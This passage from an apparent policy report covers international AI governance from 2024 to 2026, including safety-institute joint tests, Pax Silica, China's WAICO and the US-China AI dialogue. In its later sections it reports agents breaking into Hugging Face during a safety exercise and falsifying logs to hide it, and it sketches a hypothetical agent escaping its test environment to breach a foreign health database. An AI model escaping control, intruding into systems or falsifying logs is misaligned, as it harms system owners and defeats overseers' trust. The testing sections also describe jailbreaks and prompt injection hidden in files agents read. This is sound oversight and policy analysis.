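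Britain had advantages that most countries lack. Google DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, has its headquarters in London, and Britain has unusually close security ties with the United States. The government had also put £100 million into a team that became the safety institute, so it could offer companies and other governments some expertise as well as a venue.

The texts became less specific about danger as more governments signed them. The Bletchley signatories focused on frontier models and their risks. Only one of the New Delhi declaration's seven themes, secure and trusted AI, deals mainly with risk. The others include access to AI resources, economic growth, science and skills. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the meeting as a decisive turn from hazards towards spreading the benefits, and as an Indian attempt to be a counterweight to the United States and China. India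 chose that agenda, but submissions to the UN Dialogue later confirmed that it suited most of the governments present. Fortune reports that people who had hoped New Delhi would help middle powers shape AI left with mixed feelings, because there was a great deal of investment but little that was binding.

A host also cannot make a great power accept a text it dislikes. The same American administration that rejected the Paris statement signed the New Delhi declaration a year later, in the week that Kratsios again rejected global governance of AI. Neither text was binding, so the wording probably explains the different decisions. Vikaspedia lists respect for national sovereignty among the declaration's main points, and Washington asked for the same thing at the G20 seven months later. A host can get an American signature by writing what Washington already believes, but that signature is weak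 evidence of the host's influence.

### What a safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a government body whose engineers and scientists test AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and write guidance for other testers. Most cannot order a company to change a model or stop its release, and they rely on companies to give them access. In late 2024, for example, the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 during a short period before its release and gave the company their findings first, according to the American institute, now CAISI. They had done the same with an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. TIME reports that both institutes found they could "routinely" get around the Claude model's safeguards against answering harmful requests.

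Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, announced the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at the Seoul summit. The United States hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024 and became its first chair. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Some had little to contribute yet. France, for example, did not create its institute until January 2025.

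The US government presented the network as a way to make testing more consistent and spare companies conflicting rules. NIST's fact sheet *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* (2024) refers to avoiding "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". The members agreed that risk assessments should, among other things, be transparent and reproducible. Governments and foundations also promised more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, AI-generated images, video and text that people can use for fraud or abuse. The US share was $3.8 million from USAID, the foreign aid agency that the next administration closed in 2025.

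China was absent, although it had attended Bletchley (Silicon UK, *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November*). Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, told the San Francisco meeting in a recorded message that the Chinese Communist Party must not "write the rules of the road". The day before the meeting, a commission that advises Congress on China had called for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence first. On the opening day, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model that TIME described as probably the first to rival OpenAI's o1. The United States was therefore starting to cooperate with other countries on AI testing while competing with China, which it had left out.

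There was a reasonable case for leaving China out of the network. Institutes see unreleased models and learn how to defeat their safeguards, and a company would be unlikely to share such information with a network that included a Chinese government body. But the network's early work on public models and public tests involved few secrets, so Chinese scientists could have joined it without much risk. At the time of the Paris summit, several Chinese research institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as their country's counterpart to the institutes. China might have set up such a body anyway, since many other governments were doing so. The exclusion may therefore explain only why the association is outside the network.

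### The joint tests

The network has published three joint tests of whether institutes in different countries could measure the same thing in the same way. The reasons testers disagreed therefore mattered more than the scores of particular models.

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta lets anyone download. They used public sets of questions on school mathematics and reading comprehension, and the Americans also tested general knowledge in 14 languages. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the model answered 96.4 percent of the mathematics problems correctly in the American test but 89.9 percent in the Singaporean one, even though both teams had given it the same eight worked examples. By comparing code and transcripts, the teams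 traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the model's answer and how much text they let the model write. Singapore's corrected figure was 96.2 percent.

Scores on the reading test ranged from 73.3 for the British team to 82.7 for the American team, which had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent more time refining its instructions. The difference came from how much effort each team chose to put into getting the best out of the model, not from software errors. A nine-point gap on a reading test is harmless, but if governments ever set a limit on a dangerous skill, the same model could pass in London and fail in Washington because the testers wrote different instructions. The pilot therefore supports the case for a network, whoever leads it. It also led to a little coordination, as Singapore's testers changed their result after comparing it with their foreign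 colleagues' work.

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, which the network presented in Paris on 11 and 12 February 2025, around the time the United States refused to sign the summit statement. The Americans' only contribution was to comment on the cybersecurity analysis. In the main part, Singapore tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*).

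Safeguards in other languages were slightly weaker than in English, usually by no more than 10 to 15 percent, and weakest against jailbreaks. In some languages, including Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili, the models gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions anyway. The testers also had another model judge the answers and compared its verdicts with those of human reviewers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two disagreed on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers and 15 percent of the Telugu ones. The results come from one run per language and few human reviewers, so small differences between languages mean little.

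The network's most recent test, published in July 2025 when its members met in Vancouver, covered agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 160 tasks in nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to commit a crime. In others, the testers hid a malicious instruction in a file the agent had to read, or made an innocent request that could go wrong, such as posting a batch of tweets that included a password. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that a large closed model passed 46 percent of the tasks on average and a smaller downloadable one 23 percent, much lower rates than in the language test.

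These figures overstate the danger, because the testers counted some technical failures as unsafe. Agents failed to complete about 30 percent of harmless tasks in English, and a few seemed to realise that the tools were fake. The problem with automatic judging had also worsened. Depending on the language and the judge, the automatic verdict differed from the human one in 15 to 41 percent of cases, and most judges were too lenient. Seah and colleagues treat this as a finding about the tests, and it is worrying because laboratories and governments increasingly use models to check other models.

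Britain led the cybersecurity part of the July 2025 test, in which three institutes gave two open models hacking exercises and changed one setting at a time to see which settings affected the results. The United States did not take part in the test, even though one set of exercises ran on software that CAISI had written and published.

### Who controls the tests

Control of the joint tests remained with a few institutes after the United States withdrew. Adan and colleagues, a team based mainly at Oxford, recorded what every institute did in the three tests. Singapore and Britain led all three, and the United States and Japan led one each. In each test, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the main tools for analysing the results.

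Kenya, the network's only African member, wrote ten new fraud and phishing tasks for the agent test, but Singapore ran them and scored them with its own method. The automatic judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part to help with Telugu and Hindi, and the Kenyan staff who could best spot mistakes in Kiswahili had no control over the scoring tools.

Low income does not fully explain this division of labour, because Canada has never run a model in these tests either. Adan and colleagues cannot tell whether either country wanted to. Their evidence comes from published reports, which may give the leading institutes more space than the others. Still, it suggests that a government with staff, computing power and its own software can lead a technical network without leading in AI, as Singapore has done. The same distinction applies to Washington. Smaller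 members may gain little independence when one leader replaces another.

### After the change of administration

Days after the Paris summit, Britain became the first to drop "safety" from its institute's name, renaming it the AI Security Institute. In April 2025 Knight urged the Trump administration to keep leading and funding the network. In June Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the American institute into CAISI, whose name also omits "safety". He kept its role in voluntary testing, narrowed its work towards demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and told it to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation.

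The network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after its members met in San Diego in early December 2025, and Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025). Its purpose also narrowed, from reaching a common understanding of "AI safety risks and mitigations" in 2024 to measuring and evaluating what advanced AI can do and building trust so that more people would use it. The UK government attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

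*Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) places the network's renaming in a wider trend. American preferences very likely contributed, since the word "safety" had become politically awkward in Washington and the network's other members still wanted the United States to belong. But Britain had dropped the word from its own institute's name months before the United States did.

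The network kept working under the new name. Before the New Delhi summit, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026) set out the members' agreement that testers should decide what a test is for before designing it, publish their methods so that others can repeat the test, and state how uncertain the results are. The members had not settled how much detail to withhold when a published test could help someone misuse a model.

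In July 2026 the network met in Seoul alongside a large machine-learning conference and completed its first guidance document, for outside evaluators, the companies and non-profit groups that test models they did not build. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose tests, how to keep results comparable and how to get the best performance out of a model. The same problems had made the American, British and Singaporean scores differ in the pilot, so the technical work continued across the change of administration. American influence on the content also continued, because the members wrote the document to complement existing guidance from NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI.

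There have also been losses. The United States is still listed as a member, but it gave up the chair. Singapore, Canada and France wrote the papers that accompanied the guidance, and CAISI wrote none. Adan and colleagues note that by October 2026 the network had published no joint test since the one on agents. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes followed up that test without the other members in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which uses 12 routine office and web tasks, such as setting up a new employee. The San Francisco programme on synthetic content does not appear in the network's later announcements.

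The network survived partly because it had never depended heavily on American staff. Britain and Singapore had co-led the pilot and could take over the rest of the work. Membership also required little of governments, which did not have to accept any rules, so nobody in Washington had much reason to shut the network down. The lack of binding rules also limits the network's value, because an institute can agree on how to measure a dangerous ability and still have no power over a company whose model has it.

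The more sensitive testing takes place outside the network, mainly between the American and British institutes. Their partnership has survived the change of president, as their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in 2026 shows. The network's joint tests mostly used models that anyone could download, whereas the British institute has repeatedly tested American models before their release. Britain won that access without being the leading power, but keeps it only as long as American companies and their government agree. Washington's temporary ban on foreign use of two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed how quickly even allies can lose access to American AI.

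## Two coalitions, Pax Silica and China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Critics of American leadership say that US-led groups leave out some countries, which then build rival forums. The network of safety institutes was a weak test of this claim because it was small and technical. A better test began in December 2025, when the United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition on the AI supply chain. Seven months later, China and 28 other states founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai.

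### How Pax Silica began and grew

The name Pax Silica joins the Latin word for peace to silica, the mineral used to make the silicon in computer chips. Governments signed the coalition's founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. According to KBS World's *Pax Silica*, from South Korea's public broadcaster, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed alongside the United States, while the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) attended without signing. VOA (2026), the US government's broadcaster, leaves Britain off its list of founders.

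The founders agreed to work together on semiconductors, data infrastructure, software and mineral refining. They also promised to protect private investment from overproduction and dumping, and to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers who could use it to apply political pressure. The text reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* includes a paragraph near the top recalling President Trump's call for the United States to lead a new era of economic diplomacy. A copy of the *Pax Silica Declaration* that appeared on the Lithuanian government's website in September 2026 omits this paragraph. Washington may have dropped it to make the text easier for later members to sign.

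The group grew quickly. India, Qatar and the UAE joined, and Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026) reports that the European Union, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined in June 2026, around the time of the group's second summit. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean, a fellow at the think tank ORF America, counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan in the group. The United States' neighbours, Canada and Mexico, are not members. At the June summit, 35 governments signed a separate statement on the opportunities of AI. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, said the statement's message was that governments should not approach AI mainly "through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

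### What members promise and what they receive

On 15 November 2026, at a retreat in San Francisco, the United States signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, with nine partners: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. These partners made up well under half of the group, but Helberg expected Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

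Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints the full declaration. Its signatories agreed on two things to protect:

- **Sensitive technologies** are goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains that would give "hostile actors" a military or intelligence advantage, or economic leverage over the signatories, if they obtained them.
- **Critical infrastructure** covers ports, communications, energy and computer systems on which those supply chains depend, and the digital platforms that coordinate them.

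The declaration contains no duties, deadlines or penalties. Its signatories call protection "a shared endeavor", stress the importance of cooperating to enforce their own existing rules, and resolve to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five, on pro-innovation policies, the use of AI in key sectors, supply chain cooperation, security hubs, and the security of AI itself. WAM, the UAE's state news agency, reported in *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) that officials at the retreat discussed what the groups could deliver over the next six months. The declaration uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence", which some signatories take to mean artificial intelligence, according to a footnote.

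The practical benefits so far are modest. Pax Pass, a pilot project in Panama, would give approved shipments of AI hardware faster processing. Bean notes that its tracking data could also help Washington enforce export controls. Pax Silica also has a training programme with Stanford University, a planned industrial park in the Philippines, and a proposed investment fund. Much of the fund's money would come from the partners, through SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of the UAE. In August, Bean found few tangible results and no clear partnerships between governments and companies, and he urged the administration to announce concrete investments by the group's first anniversary in December.

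Bean still considers Pax Silica the best-placed group to advance American technological leadership, because the United States cannot secure the whole supply chain alone. But he warns that it will fail if partners do not see clear benefits. The San Francisco text recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" but does not oblige the United States to sell chips to any member or to keep American models available to them. Pax Silica has mostly produced dialogue, and there is little evidence yet that it has changed members' policies.

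### Whether the group aims to isolate China

When the United States launched Pax Silica, the State Department said it was about coordinating with partners who want to stay competitive and "not about isolating others," LatestLY reported. The founding declaration's parts on supply chains and the San Francisco text do not require members to stop trading with China, and the San Francisco text does not name China.

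Helberg has described the purpose more bluntly. In a speech on the website of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, he presented Pax Silica as part of a plan to win the AI race that included making American-led systems "the global default". He also accused unnamed opponents of using supply chains for political coercion. New India Abroad reports that he told Congress the question was who would control the industrial foundations of AI and who would have to depend on those who did. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) also describes the aim as competing with China on supply chains.

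The State Department's assurance is narrowly accurate, because members can still do business with China. But Beijing has good reason to see the group as directed against it. As in a security dilemma, China loses income and influence if members succeed in depending less on Chinese minerals and parts, even if they only want to protect themselves from pressure.

China responded to the San Francisco Declaration the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI was a shared asset of humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form "exclusive groupings", according to *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026). The article appeared in The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government, but VOA gives much the same account, in which Mao opposed "closed, exclusive groupings". Mao did not threaten retaliation. When reporters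 asked whether the declaration would affect the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen later that week, she said only that the two governments were in communication about it.

### From the 2023 initiative to a new organization

China objected to exclusive groups long before Pax Silica existed. In October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Xi proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative. It opposed forming groups along ideological lines to hold back other countries' AI, and called for equal rights to develop AI, respect for national sovereignty and a larger voice for developing countries. The Initiative was a statement of principles, with no members, staff or budget.

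Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, and published a thirteen-point action plan on AI governance at the same time. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before that year's conference opened. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended and called the new body a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi said the organization answered the call of the Global South (developing countries).

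The founders included China, Russia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) also lists Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian states. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* notes that no country in the European Union or the G7, a group of seven large democracies, signed. By 12 August there were 38 founding states. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports that China announced in November that it had been the first to ratify the agreement, and that many other founders had yet to do so. Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November, according to Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026).

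### Powers and money

*Интеллектуальное большинство*, a column by Сытник in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, gives the clearest account of WAICO's rules, based on the text that Russia's foreign ministry published. Сытник advises on Russia's role in BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Russia and China, so her criticisms of a Chinese project that Russia supports carry some weight.

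Any state may join the World AI Cooperation Organization. Each member has one vote in the council, which decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority, so China has no formal veto. The organization deals only with civilian AI. It can coordinate rules and technical standards, train specialists, run joint projects and match countries that need technology with those that supply it. Members settle disputes by consultation, without compulsory arbitration.

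Сытник points out that equal votes do not give members equal influence over the proposals they vote on. The headquarters are in Shanghai, and the Chinese government keeps the official copy of the agreement and the records of who has joined. The organization plans to help set technical standards but has no permanent, independent body of scientific experts. If its staff rely on Chinese engineers for advice, members could adopt standards that suit Chinese products without China having to outvote anyone. The Business Times similarly argues that WAICO does not need authority in order to shape how countries use AI.

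The funding rules allow the same kind of influence. Members pay annual dues, and the council may also accept voluntary contributions from governments, companies and individuals. The agreement does not limit how much of the budget one donor may provide, require a public register of donations or set out a procedure for conflicts of interest. China, or a Chinese company that wanted to sell to the members, could pay most of the costs without breaking any rule.

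Supporters could answer that WAICO offers something the UN does not. Сытник notes that the UN gives 193 states a place to agree on principles but does not distribute chips, computing power or rights to models. WAICO at least proposes to arrange training and supply, and poorer countries may reasonably care more about those than about who hosts the secretariat. WAICO will need results to make that case, and it is too young to have many. At its first summit, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Another Iranian official condemned American and Israeli military uses of AI there, although the organization's remit is civilian.

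### Which came first

The dates show whether WAICO could have been an answer to Pax Silica.

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bans exports of high-end AI chips to China | |
| October 2023 | Tightens the controls | Proposes the Global AI Governance Initiative |
| November 2024 | Hosts the first meeting of the network of safety institutes, without China | |
| July 2025 | Publishes its AI Action Plan | Proposes WAICO |
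| December 2025 | Launches Pax Silica | |
| June 2026 | Holds the second Pax Silica summit | |
| July 2026 | | Founds WAICO with 28 other states |
| November 2026 | Signs the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners | Ratifies the WAICO agreement |

China proposed WAICO almost five months before the United States launched Pax Silica, so the American group cannot have provoked the idea. WAICO's founding ceremony took place three weeks after the June summit, but China had announced the organization a year earlier and held the ceremony on the eve of its annual conference. Pax Silica doesn't look like a response to WAICO either, because it deals with factories, minerals and shipping, and it followed the earlier American-led Minerals Security Partnership, which NE Global reports was still active.

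China may still have been responding to earlier American policies, since the first chip controls were a year old when Xi proposed his Initiative. At the Shanghai conference in 2026 he criticised restrictions on advanced semiconductor exports, according to La Verità, and warned against "overstretching the national security concept", according to The Business Times. Beijing clearly resents being excluded by the US and uses that exclusion to recruit members.

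Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, put more weight on the groups that Western countries had already built. They scored fifteen international bodies and texts on AI, adding up to one point each for emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, and subtracting up to one point each for emphasis on rights and safety. The EU's AI Act scored −2, the lowest possible, and the network of safety institutes scored −1. China's 2023 Initiative scored +1.5 and the proposed WAICO +2. Among the others open to every state, a recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, scored highest, at +1.

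Guey and colleagues conclude that China is building an institution to contest existing ones, which political scientists call competitive regime creation. Their scores are judgments, and most of the team work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They also scored WAICO from Chinese statements of intent before its founding agreement existed, while some of its rivals had detailed legal texts. But their main observation does not depend on the exact scores. Groups led by Western governments often admitted countries that shared certain values, and the UN bodies open to all countries tied AI to human rights. That left an opening for an organization that put development first and required only that its members be states.

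China therefore seems to have largely set its own course since 2023. It wanted more say over the rules for AI, and it had been courting developing countries at the UN. American chip controls and exclusive groups gave it a grievance and probably some urgency, but it would probably have built something like the World AI Cooperation Organization without Pax Silica. The evidence for the critics' objection is stronger for the chip controls than for Pax Silica.

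Сытник reports that Washington drafted a warning that states which joined a competing Chinese system could lose their place in Pax Silica. The account is second-hand and the warning was only a draft, but it suggests that American officials see the two groups as rivals. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators claimed that Washington sought talks on AI because it feared Beijing's success in Shanghai. The timing makes this unlikely to be the main reason. Reuters reported the planned talks on 21 July, four days after the Shanghai conference opened, but Trump said that he and Xi had already discussed AI in Beijing in May.

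### States that deal with both

Kazakhstan belongs to both groups. It joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, attended the Shanghai conference and said WAICO could become a leading international institution. The WAICO agreement allows members to join other groups, so any pressure to choose would come from Washington. Kazakhstan was not one of the ten signatories in San Francisco, but neither were most other Pax Silica members, so its absence may not be significant.

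Other governments are keeping their options open with less risk. Singapore was a founder of Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration, but when Сытник wrote, it was still considering an invitation to join WAICO. Bangladesh chose to observe WAICO rather than join. Indonesia is a founding member of WAICO and not part of Pax Silica, but Bean lists it among the countries that the second phase of Pax Pass would cover. India and Brazil were missing from the first Pax Silica signing. India later joined Pax Silica, and Brazil became a founder of WAICO.

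*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) studies South Korea, Singapore and India as "technological swing states", middle powers with enough technology and freedom of action to deal with both the United States and China. Tran argues that they delay commitments, side with one power on only some subjects, and try to mediate between the two because they cannot know whose chips, models and standards will win, and a wrong choice could be expensive to reverse. All three are in Pax Silica, which fits Tran's idea of selective alignment because the coalition covers supply chains and leaves members free to work with China on other subjects.

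The behaviour of these states suggests that the two coalitions are not closed blocs. Because the texts are non-binding, Kazakhstan can sign both without breaking a promise. Signing both would become harder if Washington turned its draft warning into a rule, or if members had to apply American export controls to keep their benefits. A strict rule might also lead some members to leave the US coalition, since governments that joined to have more options would have less reason to stay.

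### The suspension of June 2026

Supporters of American leadership argue that other countries follow because they want American technology, so it matters whether partners can rely on getting it. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring it from giving any foreign national, including its own non-citizen staff, access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic decided that it could comply only by turning both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

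Mythos 5 has strong hacking skills, and Fable 5 is a version with safeguards that Anthropic had released to the public three days earlier. Anthropic said officials told it that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that CNN learned the warning came from Amazon. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and that other public models, which faced no controls, could produce similar results. Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing the company, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose and was suing over the consequences.

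The government allowed approved organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. OpenAI meanwhile limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the administration had approved.

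The second Pax Silica summit took place during the suspension. A State Department representative told The National that promoting American technology and protecting it were "not mutually exclusive". Helberg did not answer questions about Anthropic, but he said that Washington was managing the release of advanced models carefully so that friends and partners did not come under attack. This concern is reasonable because a model that can find security holes could help criminals attack hospitals in allied countries as easily as in the United States. But the order treated British hospitals the same as hostile intelligence services. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, pointed out that the same government favoured selling advanced chips to China.

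The suspension was short, and it did not stop the European Union, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands from joining Pax Silica that month. They may have decided before it happened, and supply chains matter to them for other reasons. Still, the suspension shows that membership did not protect a country's access, since Britain, a member from the start, lost both models with everyone else. AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said the suspension had raised the issue of technological sovereignty, a country's ability to rely on its own technology, and pointed to a £1.1 billion investment in AI chips.

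Other Europeans drew a similar lesson, though not only from this case. In early December 2026 France and the Netherlands brought together eight large European companies to work on chips, computing centres and AI models. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). The Netherlands has joined Pax Silica while trying to rely less on American technology and to keep the Chinese market open. Like France, it opposes a bill in the US Congress that would further restrict what the Dutch company ASML can sell to Chinese chipmakers, IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) reports.

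## The US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue of 2026

While the Trump administration was assembling Pax Silica without China, it restarted the official AI talks with Beijing, which had stopped after a single meeting in Geneva in 2024. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and discussed AI each time. The two governments now have a named dialogue and a promised line for reporting AI accidents. An American official says the presidents also reached an understanding about AI in war.

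### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The first report of new talks appeared on 6 May, a week before Trump flew to Beijing. Reuters' *US China weigh launch of official discussions on AI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that both governments were considering putting AI on the summit agenda and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading the US side. The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI* lists possible subjects, including AI models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state groups using open-source tools.

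Fudan University (2026) notes that Trump's visit to China, from 13 to 15 May, was the first by an American president in nine years. Bessent announced the AI talks on the second day. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that he told CNBC the two governments would set up a "protocol", in particular to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. China confirmed the talks five days later. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun says that the two presidents agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts of the whole summit and found that both claimed stability but meant different things by it.

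Two months passed before anyone gave a date. On 21 July, Reuters cited five unnamed people as saying the talks would take place in September, probably before Xi's return visit (*US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). The governments had not yet settled the delegations, venue or agenda (Quartz, 2026). China wanted technical rather than political discussions, a change from 2024, when a specialist in relations with the United States led its delegation.

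Shortly before Xi arrived in the United States, Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI there during the eighth round of their trade consultations, which also covered tariff cuts and new boards for trade and investment. On 24 September, a commerce ministry spokesperson called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026) reports that Bessent later said the talks covered AI agents that escape control and the use of AI by non-state groups for cyber or biological attacks.

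The White House published the results of the Washington summit late on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own text the next day. The two texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. Each announces a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. But the American text calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese text calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which the Chinese text does not use. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued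 the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

In a New York speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that the United States should "harbor no illusions" about its differences with China. World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想* points out that he made no commitment to limit the technology itself. It also reports the view of China's ambassador, Xie Feng, that cooperation may not solve every problem but that no problem can be solved without it.

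Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, for about an hour, during a summit of Pacific economies. Both governments had promised another exchange in the dialogue by then or during November. Press accounts describe a conversation between the presidents but mention no separate session for officials, so the dialogue may have had only one session, in September.

### Who proposed the talks

Washington probably proposed the dialogue, although China's official account credits both presidents with the decision. The best evidence dates from before the Beijing summit, when neither government had a success to claim. On 10 May, American officials told reporters that they wanted to "take this opportunity" to raise AI, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). Washington had already chosen Bessent for the talks, but the Wall Street Journal reported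 that Beijing had involved a vice finance minister, Liao Min, without formally naming Bessent's counterpart.

Later accounts also say that Washington started the dialogue, but they are weaker evidence. Mint's *US-China AI Dialogue*, which uses the word "initiated", is a short introduction to a video. The Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times wanted to portray Washington as anxious.

The evidence of US leadership is clearer for the incident channel. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials announced plans for it before the two presidents met in Washington. Bessent said he would propose the notification process. China seems to have accepted the idea with little resistance. Nobody has said who wrote the first draft of the September text, and the two countries have taken turns as host.

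Bessent believes that the American lead made the talks possible. In May he told CNBC that he did not think there would be discussions if China were ahead, and that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Supporters of American leadership similarly argue that other governments join talks because the United States is strong. But Bessent gave another reason in the interview that Brown reported, with Mike Allen on The Axios Show, saying that Chinese officials "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are". If they were starting to worry about their own models, they had a motive to talk regardless of which country was ahead.

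### What an incident channel needs

The two governments have published no rules for the channel, and Berkowitz notes that outsiders do not know which incidents would qualify or what one government would have to tell the other. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow was simpler, because the leaders at each end could ask their own armed forces what was happening. With AI, a private company may know about an accident hours or weeks before its government does.

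The channel would have to handle incidents such as an AI agent breaking into a foreign government's system. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data.

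Suppose an American company tests an agent over a weekend, and the agent leaves its test environment and enters the database of a Chinese provincial health authority. Engineers in China see an intrusion from American servers that looks like the work of an American intelligence agency, and officials in Beijing start discussing how to respond. The channel would have to deliver a believable explanation before the officials decide, and delivering one takes several steps.

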